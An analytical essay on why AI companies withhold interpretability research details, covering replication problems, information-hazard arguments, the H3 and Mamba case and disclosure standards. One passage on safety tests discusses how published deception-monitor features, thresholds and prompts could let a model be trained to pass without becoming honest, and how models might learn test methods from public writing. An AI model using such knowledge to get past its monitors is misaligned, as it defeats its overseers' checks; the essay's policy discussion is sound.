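Some code is of little use outside the company that wrote it. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the tool that Anthropic was then using for essentially all its interpretability work. Researchers used it to attach a short function to a named point inside a model, where the function recorded or changed the activations. The tool had only about 1,000 lines of code, but it depended heavily on Anthropic's software for running large models across many processors. Elhage and colleagues called it "very tied" to the company's model code and infrastructure, and offered to talk to other labs that wanted to build something similar.

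Protecting secrets can also add to the work of releasing code. The named points have labels such as "layers.4.mlp.post_activation", so a script that recorded activations at every layer could reveal how many layers the model has. Someone would have to check each script for such clues before releasing it.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the description of the tool and now works at Google DeepMind, described a related difficulty to 80,000 Hours in September 2025. He imagined a "Golden Rule Gemini", for which the company would find the concept of being ethical inside its Gemini model and keep it switched on. This would take very little extra computation, but engineers would have to add it to complex, highly optimised code that many other people use to run the model, and those people might worry that the change would break something. Nanda was discussing putting safety techniques into products, not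 releasing code. But a steering experiment built into such a system would be hard to separate from it, whereas the same experiment on an open-weight model may need only a short script.

Engineering work for outsiders also takes time away from the next experiment. An SAE's training data has to be in random order, or the SAE may learn patterns that come only from the order. Anthropic first split the shuffling into many jobs, each of which read the whole dataset and wrote out its share of the result. This was quick to program, but reading the data took hours and eventually days. In the new version, each job reads only a slice of the data, shuffles it and divides it among many files, and the team repeats the process until each file fits in memory. With 100 files per job, three passes can shuffle a petabyte. Anthropic took the idea from a public blog post and explained it openly.

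The same post also suggests why the code behind a new result may not be ready to release. Many research ideas fail, so Anthropic doesn't invest heavily in infrastructure for an idea until the idea has had some success. The first results therefore tend to come from code that the team expects to replace. The interpretability team had 18 members at the time and was trying to hire at least five senior engineers, and preparing old code for outsiders would have taken time from the small team's other work.

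After publishing the circuit-tracing papers, Anthropic worked around the problem by releasing a separate library for open-weight models. Anthropic says that two researchers in its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Outsiders can use it to apply the method to other models, but they still can't check the software that produced the results on Haiku.

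### Informal notes and unnoticed details

Descriptions are also incomplete because of the format in which teams publish. In an informal update from May 2023, Anthropic said that some of its points were minor and that it was unlikely ever to write a paper about them. It repeated this in its July 2024 notes and asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Lewis Smith and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team have also published "snippets" of research that they didn't consider suitable for a paper. If these teams could publish only full papers, they would probably often publish nothing. Informal notes therefore increase the total amount that companies disclose, even though each note may be too sketchy to work from.

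Relying on an informal source becomes a problem when a replicator needs an exact number. For instance, the recruitment post gives a figure of 100 billion data points, but the 2023 paper implies 10 billion (250 tokens from each of 40 million passages). Perhaps the post's figure includes data that the team had collected for other runs. A team planning storage for a replication would need to know which figure to use.

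Sometimes researchers omit a detail because they don't know that it matters. In July 2024, Anthropic reported trying to reproduce a key result from its own 2021 paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The original paper contained tables of simple patterns in a one-layer model, in which an earlier token and the current one together make a particular next token more likely. The team found the result "quite fiddly to reproduce", because it was unexpectedly sensitive to small differences in how they trained the model. In the best runs, about 25% to 75% of the table entries were interpretable patterns of this kind. Anthropic advised researchers to be suspicious of any table with less than about 10%, since they might be "interpreting" patterns that aren't really there.

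Secrecy can't explain this difficulty, because the company was repeating its own work. If nobody knew in 2021 which training details mattered, the original team could hardly have listed them all, even under a policy of publishing everything that seemed important. Releasing the original code and model would have been more reliable, because other researchers could then have found the settings that affected the results themselves.

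### Review before publication

Company review can delay a paper or stop it. The most specific allegations come from anonymous sources and concern Google DeepMind. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead in AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper's report that "strategic" papers about generative AI faced a six-month embargo and that researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing the papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for general use.

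Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also accused DeepMind of withholding work that showed weaker performance by Google's models, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company doesn't allow some papers with sensitive information about Gemini to be published at all. DeepMind's defence, as Joshua Berkowitz summarises it, is that researchers learn early under the rules what they will be able to publish, which avoids wasted effort, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

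These reports are about generative AI research in general, so they are weak evidence about interpretability. A six-month delay doesn't remove details from a paper, although the company may have replaced the model by the time the paper appears. Holding back unflattering results would do more damage, because outsiders would see a biased selection of findings. DeepMind's interpretability team did publish negative results in April 2024, a year before the *Financial Times* report. But those results were about research methods, and a company risks less by reporting that a method failed than by reporting failures of its product.

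Emmanuel Ameisen gave a first-hand account of Anthropic's thinking in *The Utility of Interpretability*, a Latent Space podcast interview recorded after the circuit-tracing papers came out. An interviewer asked whether the company had debated publishing the papers at all, since future models might learn from them how researchers inspect models. Ameisen called the question a dinnertime conversation topic and described the decision as a trade-off. Publishing could persuade more people to work on interpretability, which the team considers important and tractable, and he thought Anthropic had so far "erred on the side" of publishing.

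The interviewers also asked about publishing how to build models like Claude. Ameisen said that more senior people make those decisions, but suggested that the same reasoning counts against publishing, because safety research has to be ready before models get too capable. *Core views on AI safety* makes a similar distinction. Ameisen's answer is one researcher's impression, and he didn't describe who approves a paper or decides which numbers to take out.

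The interview also suggests that some details get less attention because they do less to attract recruits. Team members draw each illustration in the circuit-tracing papers individually, and Ameisen said he had spent a good amount of time aligning arrows. When someone asked at a team meeting who had joined at least partly because of one of the team's papers, everyone raised a hand. Clear, attractive papers evidently help Anthropic recruit, but a complete table of training settings probably doesn't, so a team short of time has little reason to prepare one.

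Anthropic's public commitments also focus more on findings than on methods. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), Anthropic promises to assess its models' behaviour and tendencies, to include findings from interpretability in these assessments, and to publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, or in separate Risk Reports. The company could keep this promise without publishing the prompts or steering strengths it used.

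### Which omissions the reasons cover

The table lists details that someone replicating the Sonnet study might want. "None" means that Templeton and colleagues give no specific reason for omitting the detail, though their list of examples may be incomplete.

| Detail | Stated reason for withholding it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Safety and competition | How much performance Anthropic gets from each parameter |
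| Units on plots | Safety and competition | The model's width, and from it a rough size |
| Real tokenizer | Safety and competition | Perhaps which languages Anthropic prioritised |
| Learning rates | None | Training compute, if the fitted curve is also public |
| Ordinary prompts | None | Very little |
| Raw steering values | None | A faint clue to the width |
| Rule for choosing features | None | Nothing about how Anthropic built Sonnet |

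Neither stated reason easily explains why companies leave out prompts. A prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of a model is an exception, but most interpretability prompts are ordinary sentences. Anthropic has published some of its own in full, including one in its July 2024 notes that asks Claude to rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant a concept is to a passage. The company is therefore probably not worried about revealing prompts in general. Missing prompts are more likely due to limited space or effort.

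Disclosing steering strengths takes slightly more care, because a feature's raw activity can depend on the model's width. Templeton and colleagues scaled the activations so that their average squared length equaled the width. A feature responsible for a quarter of that squared length would have a raw activity of 32 in a model with a width of 4,096, and 64 in one with a width of 16,384. An outsider who doesn't know the feature's share couldn't estimate the width well from the raw value. The paper avoids disclosing even that value by giving strengths as multiples of each feature's highest activity. If the texts that produced those maxima are public, there is no obvious reason not to identify them.

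Neither reason applies to how researchers choose features. Templeton and colleagues say they picked the first four features they present because these had straightforward interpretations, which would make automated scoring more reliable, and they warn that the four aren't representative. That explains the choice, but readers still don't know how many candidates the team looked at, and a competitor would learn nothing about how to build Sonnet from that number.

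The team may not have counted its attempts. Anthropic describes its interpretability research as very exploratory from day to day, and someone browsing through features for an interesting one probably doesn't write down every feature they reject. Or the team may have left the number out because a low success rate would make the paper less impressive. The paper doesn't show which explanation is right. If the team kept no count, a promise to disclose more afterwards wouldn't help, and researchers would need to record the number of attempts during the search.

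## The case that interpretability findings can be hazardous

One argument for keeping some interpretability research private, apart from protecting companies' products, is that publishing it could cause harm. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. The harm here is mostly a capabilities externality, which means that safety research unintentionally helps people make models more capable. That is a drawback of publishing for anyone who fears that AI is becoming powerful faster than people are learning to control it.

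### Soares's argument for closure

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, made this argument in 2023. He supports interpretability and considers it some of the best research that large numbers of people can do in small steps. But he urges researchers to keep their work private if they come to understand models well enough to advance capabilities significantly. He accepts that this would slow the research, so he proposes a network across organisations whose members would share what they learn freely with one another and commit not to use it to advance capabilities.

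His argument depends on the order in which discoveries arrive. He guessed in 2023 that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder the growth it needed. But he expects that a field successful enough to matter for safety will come across serious capability improvements before it has made AI safe, so it will have to go private before that point. A record of harmless results doesn't refute him, because he would expect one from a field that still understands little. Somebody would also have to recognise in advance that the point was near, and he offers no test for this.

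Members of the network would also have to keep its findings secret. If each of 20 members had a 1% chance of leaking a finding in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. With 200 members it would be about 87%. These percentages are illustrative and assume that members leak independently, but they show why a network large enough to replace open publication would struggle to keep findings secret. Soares thinks it is much more important for people who work directly on capabilities to keep their ideas private.

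### Hobbhahn and Chan's case-by-case approach

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, also took up the question in 2023 and concluded that it has no general answer. They propose weighing how much a piece of work advances alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) against how much it advances capabilities. They describe three ways interpretability work could advance capabilities. A result might directly improve a model, although they knew of no case where an attempt to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. It might give a capabilities researcher an idea for a new design. Or interpretability tools might speed up ordinary development, for example by letting a developer check whether a round of training taught the model a particular concept.

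The risk varies with the type of work. Hobbhahn and Chan are most cautious about foundational insights, which could change how developers design or train models. They worry less about methods that detect whether a model represents something, and very little about further evidence for a known result. They recommend showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing low-risk work widely. Between these extremes, an author can choose a specialist forum, a preprint or a conference, each of which tends to reach more readers with no particular interest in safety than the one before.

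They advise caution when in doubt, partly because nobody can take back a publication and partly because a few findings probably account for most of the effect. A good track record is weak evidence of safety when harm is rare and large. If one finding in a hundred led to a major capability advance, a team that published 20 findings would still have an 82% chance of seeing no such advance. They also tell newcomers without a mentor not to worry much, since a first project is very unlikely to do serious harm.

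They think a tool's potential to advance capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, an assumption that makes it difficult to weigh one against the other. If the proportion were the same for every finding, this comparison would never favour publishing one finding over another. It is useful only if some research helps alignment disproportionately and researchers can tell which research that is.

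In the discussion below *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the H3 architecture, one commenter argues that general knowledge about networks will mostly benefit capabilities, because alignment is harder than improving capabilities and has fewer people working on it. The commenter therefore proposes that researchers study something specific to alignment, such as how models represent values, and report only the results that bear on it. Another commenter disagrees that capabilities would benefit most. If developers already have many ways to improve a model, one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach to a hard problem could be extremely valuable. This commenter adds that narrow projects can miss dangers that nobody has thought to look for. These objections weaken the general case for secrecy, but a particular finding could still help capabilities a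 great deal.

### What H3 borrowed from interpretability

The main test case is an architecture called H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos". Transformers use attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones. If the text doubles in length, the number of comparisons roughly quadruples. A state space model avoids this by reading the text in order and keeping a memory of fixed size:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B uₜ

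yₜ = C hₜ + D uₜ

Here uₜ is the input for token t, hₜ is the memory after that token and yₜ is the output. The model learns A, B, C and D during training, and in the early versions they stay the same for every token. This meant the early versions took little compute to run, but they were worse at language than transformers.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, drew on Anthropic's 2022 research on induction heads. An induction head is a part of a transformer that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The Anthropic team, led by Catherine Olsson, had argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a transformer's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. Fu and colleagues tested small two-layer models on two related artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, the model has to recall the token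 that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2".

Attention solved both tasks perfectly. Gated State Spaces, an existing state space model designed for language, scored 6.8% on the first, where guessing would give 5%, and 78% on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that such models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens across the text. They designed a layer to supply both:

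output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

Q, K and V are three transformations of the input, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later another "a". The shift component holds the most recent tokens, so when the model reads "3", it can detect that the previous token was "a". The first multiplication then lets "3" through to the diagonal component, which can hold it for the rest of the text. The second multiplication releases it when "a" appears again. With this layer, the model scored 100% and 99.8%.

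The improvement carried over to real text. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The models had about 125 million parameters, and the comparable transformer scored 20.6.

| State space layer | Without attention | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

On its own, the H3 layer closed most of the gap to the transformer. In the hybrid models, however, it was only 0.2 points better than the older layer, which had failed the recall tasks. The hybrids' two attention layers can apparently do most of the recall themselves. This matters for judging the case because the large models later built on this work are also hybrids.

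Fu and colleagues also trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, which predicted text better than transformers of the same size and could generate it 2.4 times as fast. FlashConv, a faster way of running state space models on graphics processors, helped make this practical. It drew on earlier work on efficient attention and used nothing from research on induction heads.

### Whether the advance lasted

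*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* brought H3 to the attention of more safety researchers. Its author thought the architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but took H3 as evidence that understanding models leads to capability advances as well as safety. The Hyena paper, which introduced a later architecture built on H3, also credited research on the inner workings of transformers.

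Chan replied in the comments that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but that as far as he knew, none of these had contributed to state-of-the-art models or held up at larger scale. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods given more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human knowledge. He wrote that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much in either direction. But he conceded that with so few lasting advances, we can learn little from each case, and that a single advance inspired by interpretability could have a very large effect.

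*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), co-written by one of H3's designers, combined H3's design with a standard transformer component. In Mamba, unlike in H3, B, C and a quantity that controls how strongly each token updates the memory all depend on the current token. The model can therefore store a relevant token and ignore a filler word, which a state space model with fixed values can't do. Gu and Dao say they built on intuition from two artificial tasks, selective copying and induction heads. They reported that Mamba with three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

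After reading the Mamba paper, Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete capabilities externalities. He had argued earlier that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models, and he now thought that argument was substantially weaker. He still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, since researchers had long studied models on toy tasks.

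By 2026, developers had scaled the design up much further. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super alternates Mamba-2 layers with attention and mixture-of-experts layers, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger model with the same architecture.

| Model | Link to the earlier work | Largest size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| H3 | Artificial tasks related to induction heads | 2.7 billion |
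| Mamba | H3's design, and the induction-heads task | about 3 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Mamba-2 layers, alongside attention | 120 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Same architecture as Super | 550 billion |

NVIDIA trained Ultra on 20 trillion tokens and reports that the model's accuracy is on par with other leading open models. Ultra generated long outputs 5.9 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen 3.5. NVIDIA took these measurements itself and ran Ultra on different software from the other models, so the architecture may not explain the whole difference. NVIDIA says that combining Mamba with attention significantly improves speed, because attention layers have to store data about all the earlier text.

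Chan's original claim that no such advance had persisted with scaling is therefore out of date. It is harder to say whether one has reached the best models, since the companies that sell the leading closed models don't generally publish their architectures. The advance also mainly improves efficiency, though more efficient generation makes it practical to run a model on longer tasks.

Interpretability's contribution is much less certain. Associative recall came from earlier work, so Fu and colleagues might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's paper. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, credits H3 with first closing most of the gap in language modelling, but it also describes FlashConv, the engineering part of H3's legacy, as a direct ancestor of the later software that makes these models fast. The hybrid results above suggest that once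 a model has some attention layers, the recall ability that interpretability helped design adds little to accuracy. Researchers still use the recall tasks, however, and *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) is one of several recent papers on how well such models recall earlier text. Interpretability probably sped up this line of research, but none of these papers shows by how much.

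Supporters of interpretability cite the same history as a success. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, lists H3 among several improvements that came from interpretability. He also answers the appeal to the Bitter Lesson by arguing that studying a model needn't lead to a complicated, hand-built design. His example is positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token is in the text. Researchers studied the weaknesses of the early schemes and found replacements that helped make very long prompts possible. Improved positional encodings were also one of the answers when someone in the discussion of H3 asked which additions to neural networks had survived the Bitter Lesson. If Potts is right about their origin, interpretability had contributed to a lasting advance before Mamba.

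But Potts was writing to defend his field, and he counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. Under such a broad definition, many ordinary improvements to AI would qualify, and a policy of withholding interpretability findings would have to cover much of machine learning. The evidence for a hazard is stronger in the narrower case of induction heads, where the designers named the finding and based a test on it.

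That case also shows how hard it would be to follow Soares's advice. Anthropic published its research on induction heads in 2022, and a descendant of H3 did not reach 550 billion parameters until 2026. A reviewer in 2022 would have had to predict that an account of how transformers copy text would help people design models that rely less on attention. Hobbhahn and Chan's categories might not have made the decision clear either, since the paper described one mechanism but also made a general claim about how transformers learn from prompts.

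### Hazardous findings and hazardous details

Fu and colleagues took from Anthropic the idea that transformers rely on finding an earlier token and copying what followed it, and that this could be turned into a simple test. They chose a text length of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 20 for their own version of the induction-head task, and they took the training settings for their larger models from GPT-3, a capabilities project. H3 could still have followed if Anthropic had published the same claim without any learning rates or prompts. If the finding was hazardous, the only effective precaution would have been not to announce it.

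Once a method is public, withholding its settings only delays a competent team until it recovers them, and safety researchers outside the large companies are likely to lose the most time. Suppose that a team without the original settings has to train 20 versions of a transcoder to find one that works, and that each takes 210 hours on one processor, as Ameisen and colleagues estimate for the smaller Gemma 2 model. A company with 20 spare processors can train them all at once and finish in about nine days, the same time as a single run with the right settings. A university group with one processor needs 175 days, which is over five months longer than if it had the settings. Real searches may not divide up this neatly, but a team with more hardware can generally try more values at once.

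Details such as a model's size or training mixture are more sensitive than a method's settings, but the safety benefit of keeping them secret still depends on what others have published. NVIDIA released Ultra's weights, much of its data and its training recipe, and states that the model has 108 layers and a width of 8,192. A developer who wants to build a capable, efficient model can start there. A closed model's size is still informative if the model is much better than Ultra, but hiding it does less for safety than it would if nobody published such recipes.

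The reasoning about delay fails when the person who would misuse a detail couldn't work it out on their own. For example, a team might find a feature that makes an open-weight model refuse dangerous requests. A competent group that read about the finding could probably locate the feature itself. Someone with little skill might not manage that, but could use a published file that switches the feature off. Withholding the file would prevent some misuse, at least until somebody else released one.

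The argument also fails when outsiders would need a long time to work out the missing details, or when even a short delay is valuable. Some settings take months of expensive trial and error to find, and engineering knowledge that exists only inside one company may take longer still. If a finding exposes a weakness in a model that people already use, a delay of even two weeks could give the developer time to fix it. In that case, the company can set a date for releasing the details so that other researchers don't lose them for good.

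Safety tests are a different kind of exception, because their details can be hazardous even when the finding is harmless. Announcing that a company monitors a model's activations for signs of deception does little damage, but publishing the exact features, thresholds and test prompts could let a developer train a model that passes the test without becoming more honest. Hobbhahn and Chan compare this to leaking a test set, and recommend keeping some evaluations in reserve. A newer worry is that later models will be trained on public writing about safety, and might learn from it how developers test them or pick up the misbehaviour it describes. A company could reduce both risks by keeping a few current tests private and publishing the settings of the tests it has retired.

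## The case for fuller disclosure

Several researchers argue that interpretability claims should meet the same standards of disclosure as other scientific claims. Publishing most of the details that companies leave out would help replicators and harm nobody. The exceptions are hazardous findings and safety tests still in use.

The case for fuller disclosure is strongest when a claim is about safety. If Anthropic were wrong about how Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme, other researchers would lose some time. If a company searched a new model for signs of deception, missed them, and released the model, the mistake could affect everyone who relied on that search. The company also benefits from a reassuring result, so outsiders have more reason than usual to check it.

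### What machine learning already expects

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires authors to fill in a checklist about their paper. The 2026 version has 16 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or not applicable and a sentence or two of justification. The organisers reject any paper without the checklist and publish the answers alongside accepted papers.

The fourth question is whether the authors disclose "all the information needed to reproduce the main experimental results", to the extent that it affects the paper's conclusions. Authors can meet this standard with code and data, detailed instructions, access to a hosted model, or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters). NeurIPS lets authors restrict access to closed models, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

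A hosted model is enough for a study of what a model writes. An interpretability study needs activations, which an ordinary chat service doesn't return. If Templeton and colleagues had submitted their study of Claude 3 Sonnet to NeurIPS under the 2026 rules, they would probably have had to answer like this:

| NeurIPS question | What the Sonnet study provides | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information to reproduce the main results | Equations and steering procedure, but no route to Sonnet's activations | No |
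| Open code and data | A feature browser | No |
| Training settings, and how the team chose them | SAE sizes, penalty coefficient and selection procedure, but no final learning rates or step counts | Partly |
| Compute for each experiment | No usable figure | No |

These answers wouldn't necessarily have led NeurIPS to reject the paper. NeurIPS tells reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor among several, and a justified "no" is generally not a reason for rejection. Its 2022 guidelines gave "no because the code is proprietary" as an example of an acceptable answer, and its online guide still had that wording in April 2026. So in practice, a company mainly has to admit each gap and explain it in public. Even that would be an improvement on the Sonnet paper, which introduces its omissions with "such as", so the list may be incomplete.

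The question about compute is poorly suited to closed models. NeurIPS asks for a figure for every run, and an SAE's figure would let readers calculate the model's width. A company therefore has a good reason to answer "no", and can instead report how much compute its method needs on an open model, as Anthropic did for circuit tracing.

NeurIPS also accepts dependence on closed software as a reason for not releasing code, provided that the software doesn't contain the algorithm the authors claim as their contribution. By that standard, Anthropic could keep its system for running Claude private, but would have to release the code that trains the SAE or explain why not.

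Conference checklists don't apply to reports that a company publishes on its own website, which is where Anthropic publishes most of its interpretability work, in its Transformer Circuits Thread. The newest incentive for replication also leaves out such reports. In 2026, NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official conference track, after eight editions. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes confirmations, partial replications and failures, but only of work published in top conferences and journals since 2025. As worded, this excludes replications of Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing papers, although a team could still submit one to the journal that reviews papers for the track.

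### Hand-picked examples and missing comparisons

In May 2024, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would achieve. When the Sonnet paper appeared later that month, he judged that it had achieved three of them. For each achievement he had given a probability p, and he added 1 − p points if the paper achieved it and subtracted p if it didn't, for a total of −0.74. This total equals the number of achievements minus the sum of the probabilities, so by his own measure the paper fell only slightly short of the about 3.7 achievements he had expected.

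Casper's objections were more serious than the score. He called the results illustrative examples and cherry-picked proofs of concept, and complained that Anthropic hadn't shown that SAEs could compete with other methods on any practical task. Researchers already had many ways to change a model's behaviour, including fine-tuning and simpler kinds of steering. Casper wanted an experiment in which researchers chose a list of changes in advance and then used SAEs to make them. He conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE needs a lot of compute before anyone can use it.

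Casper also argued that peer review, which Anthropic had bypassed, normally catches problems such as the paper's failure to discuss earlier work on interpretability illusions, which are explanations that look convincing but fail further tests. He was starting to wonder whether "safety washing", or making a company look more concerned with safety than it is, explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. As evidence that overselling causes harm, he cited a policy memo that dismissed worries about AI being a "black box" on the grounds that recent advances had resolved them.

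Several people defended Anthropic in the comments. One pointed out that Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability research, had told *The New York Times* that many challenges remained, and another blamed the memo's authors, at the venture capital firm a16z, for misrepresenting the research. Casper accepted these points as basically fair, but thought that claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had contributed to the misunderstanding. Another commenter argued that it was important to find out whether SAEs worked on large models at all, and that independent researchers couldn't run that experiment, though they could run many of the others Casper wanted. The commenter said they would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on testing the robustness of its approach within a year.

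Anthropic made some progress in that time. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues disclosed a rough success rate for their method, and the companion paper included tests on passages that the team had not individually picked. Comparisons with simpler methods have improved less in Anthropic's papers. The small comparison in the Sonnet paper could not show SAE features failing. Outside the company, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends MIB, a 2025 benchmark with standard tasks and private test sets for comparing methods that locate circuits.

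Disclosure would fix only part of what Casper objected to. A team can address the suspicion of cherry-picking by publishing the number of cases it tried. But if it never ran a comparison, it has no result to disclose and has to do another experiment.

### When an example is enough

Two Anthropic researchers, Olah and Jermyn, had already defended the use of striking examples in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* in March 2024. They argue that young sciences depend heavily on qualitative observations because nobody yet knows what to measure. Statistics can mislead in such a field. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have the same means, standard deviations and correlations, but their plots look completely different. Olah and Jermyn report that promising statistics for the tanh penalty misled their own team until it inspected the features.

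"Reflections on Qualitative Research" suggests that a hand-picked example can be good evidence if it shows a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, he had found something real, even if he had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting samples and never reported them.

A single example can be enough to show that something exists. If one feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, the model very probably represents the bridge, however many other features the team rejected. But many safety claims are about how often something happens. A company that says it can detect deception needs to know how many deceptive answers its method misses, which it can't learn from a single example.

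Disclosure also matters more when the evidence is qualitative. Olah and Jermyn warn that researchers can very easily fool themselves with such work, and that the structure they see may come from somewhere other than the model. For example, some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a network produce detailed pictures that mostly copy the original image. To rule out similar mistakes with a language model, readers need to see the raw examples and know how the team processed them. Anthropic's feature browsers help, but the simplified tokenizer in the Sonnet paper makes this harder.

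### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

A reader who has all the files may still not know why an experiment supports its conclusion. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) want researchers who make causal claims to follow economists and state the "identification assumptions" that connect the experiment to its conclusion.

Activation patching, a common way of testing what a component does, shows why they matter. The researcher runs a model on two prompts, for instance one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and asks which city the monument is in. The researcher then repeats the Colosseum run with the activations of one component k copied over from the Eiffel Tower run. If F measures how strongly the model favours "Paris", the effect of the component is

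Δ(k) = F(Colosseum run with k copied over) − F(Colosseum run)

A large Δ(k) suggests that k carries information about the location, assuming the copied activations act through the route the model normally uses. If they instead activate a dormant route, the explanation is wrong even though the effect is real. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that a version of this method can produce this illusion.

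Lin and Liu's proposal has five requirements. Authors should state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, and if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should have a numbered list of assumptions, with the evidence for each. For each core assumption, authors should run a test, work out how much a violation would change the result, or say what finding would count against it. They should also discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

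For the Sonnet study, this would take perhaps a page. Lin and Liu list four assumptions behind causal claims about SAE features, including that each feature can't be split into smaller ones and that the SAE captures all the features that matter. Templeton and colleagues published evidence against both, since their San Francisco feature split and some London boroughs had no feature. But readers have to work out for themselves what these results imply for the steering experiments. Successful steering shows that a feature affects the output, but the feature would have that effect even if the SAE had divided the model's concepts arbitrarily. Anthropic could have explained this without revealing anything about Sonnet's size.

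The evidence that researchers generally omit such statements is weaker than Lin and Liu suggest. They audited ten papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed assumptions partially, and four, including both of Anthropic's SAE studies, didn't state any. Only one person assessed the papers, which Lin and Liu had selected deliberately. They also describe Anthropic's 2023 study as being about GPT-2, but Anthropic had trained its own one-layer model. In a second audit, of 30 papers, two assessors again found no such section, but they saw only abstracts and basic facts such as the title and venue, which would hardly reveal a section of the main text. The assessors also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions at all (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The proposal doesn't depend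 on these counts, though, because a causal claim needs its assumptions whether or not other papers state theirs.

Authors could also state which other models they expect a claim to apply to. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding this. Two models might have components that do the same job but sit in different places or emerge at different points in training. He studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, in small open models of four sizes, each trained nine times from different random starting points. The heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied more. A replicator who looked only in the layer named in a paper could therefore miss a component in another layer. If a company said it expected a feature to exist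 in other models but not necessarily at the same depth, replicators would know to search several layers.

### A public record of what each claim depends on

Lan and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Martian, are more concerned with what happens after publication. Two peer-reviewed papers had given conflicting explanations of the same behaviour before a third showed that both were partly right. The group argues that much of the useful criticism of interpretability research is scattered across forum comments, chat servers and social media, where newcomers can't find it and it may disappear.

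One proposal is a public website where researchers could post replications, negative results and partial results, and comment on a single plot or choice of metric. Contributors would get credit for small corrections, which now do little for a career. Researchers would also debate proposed guidelines on the site and revise them as evidence came in. The proposal includes a system to record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If an experiment or assumption turned out to be wrong, the system would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them.

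With such a record, a researcher who looked up Anthropic's report that the tanh penalty had failed could have found the later recommendation and the open question of which modification had solved the problem. The site would also cover reports that never go through peer review, because outsiders could comment on them without a company's permission.

Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with a hypothetical study of a model that reads patients' descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The researchers claim to have found the components responsible, and the auditors begin by collecting the exact model, tokenizer, random seeds, code and test set. They reproduce the main plots easily, but then notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent".

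This probability can rise even when the score for "urgent" does not rise relative to the score for "not urgent". A language model gives every possible next token a score, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities. Suppose the exponentiated scores are 1 for "urgent", 1 for "not urgent" and 2 for all other tokens together. The probability of "urgent" is then 1/4, or 25%. If patching a component reduces the figure for the other tokens from 2 to 0.5, the probability rises to 1/2.5, or 40%, although "urgent" and "not urgent" still have equal scores. When the auditors compare the scores of the two answers directly, they find that several of the supposedly important components have little or no effect.

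If the model had been closed, the auditors could have criticised the choice of metric after reading the paper, but they couldn't have calculated how much that choice mattered unless the company had released the scores for both answers.

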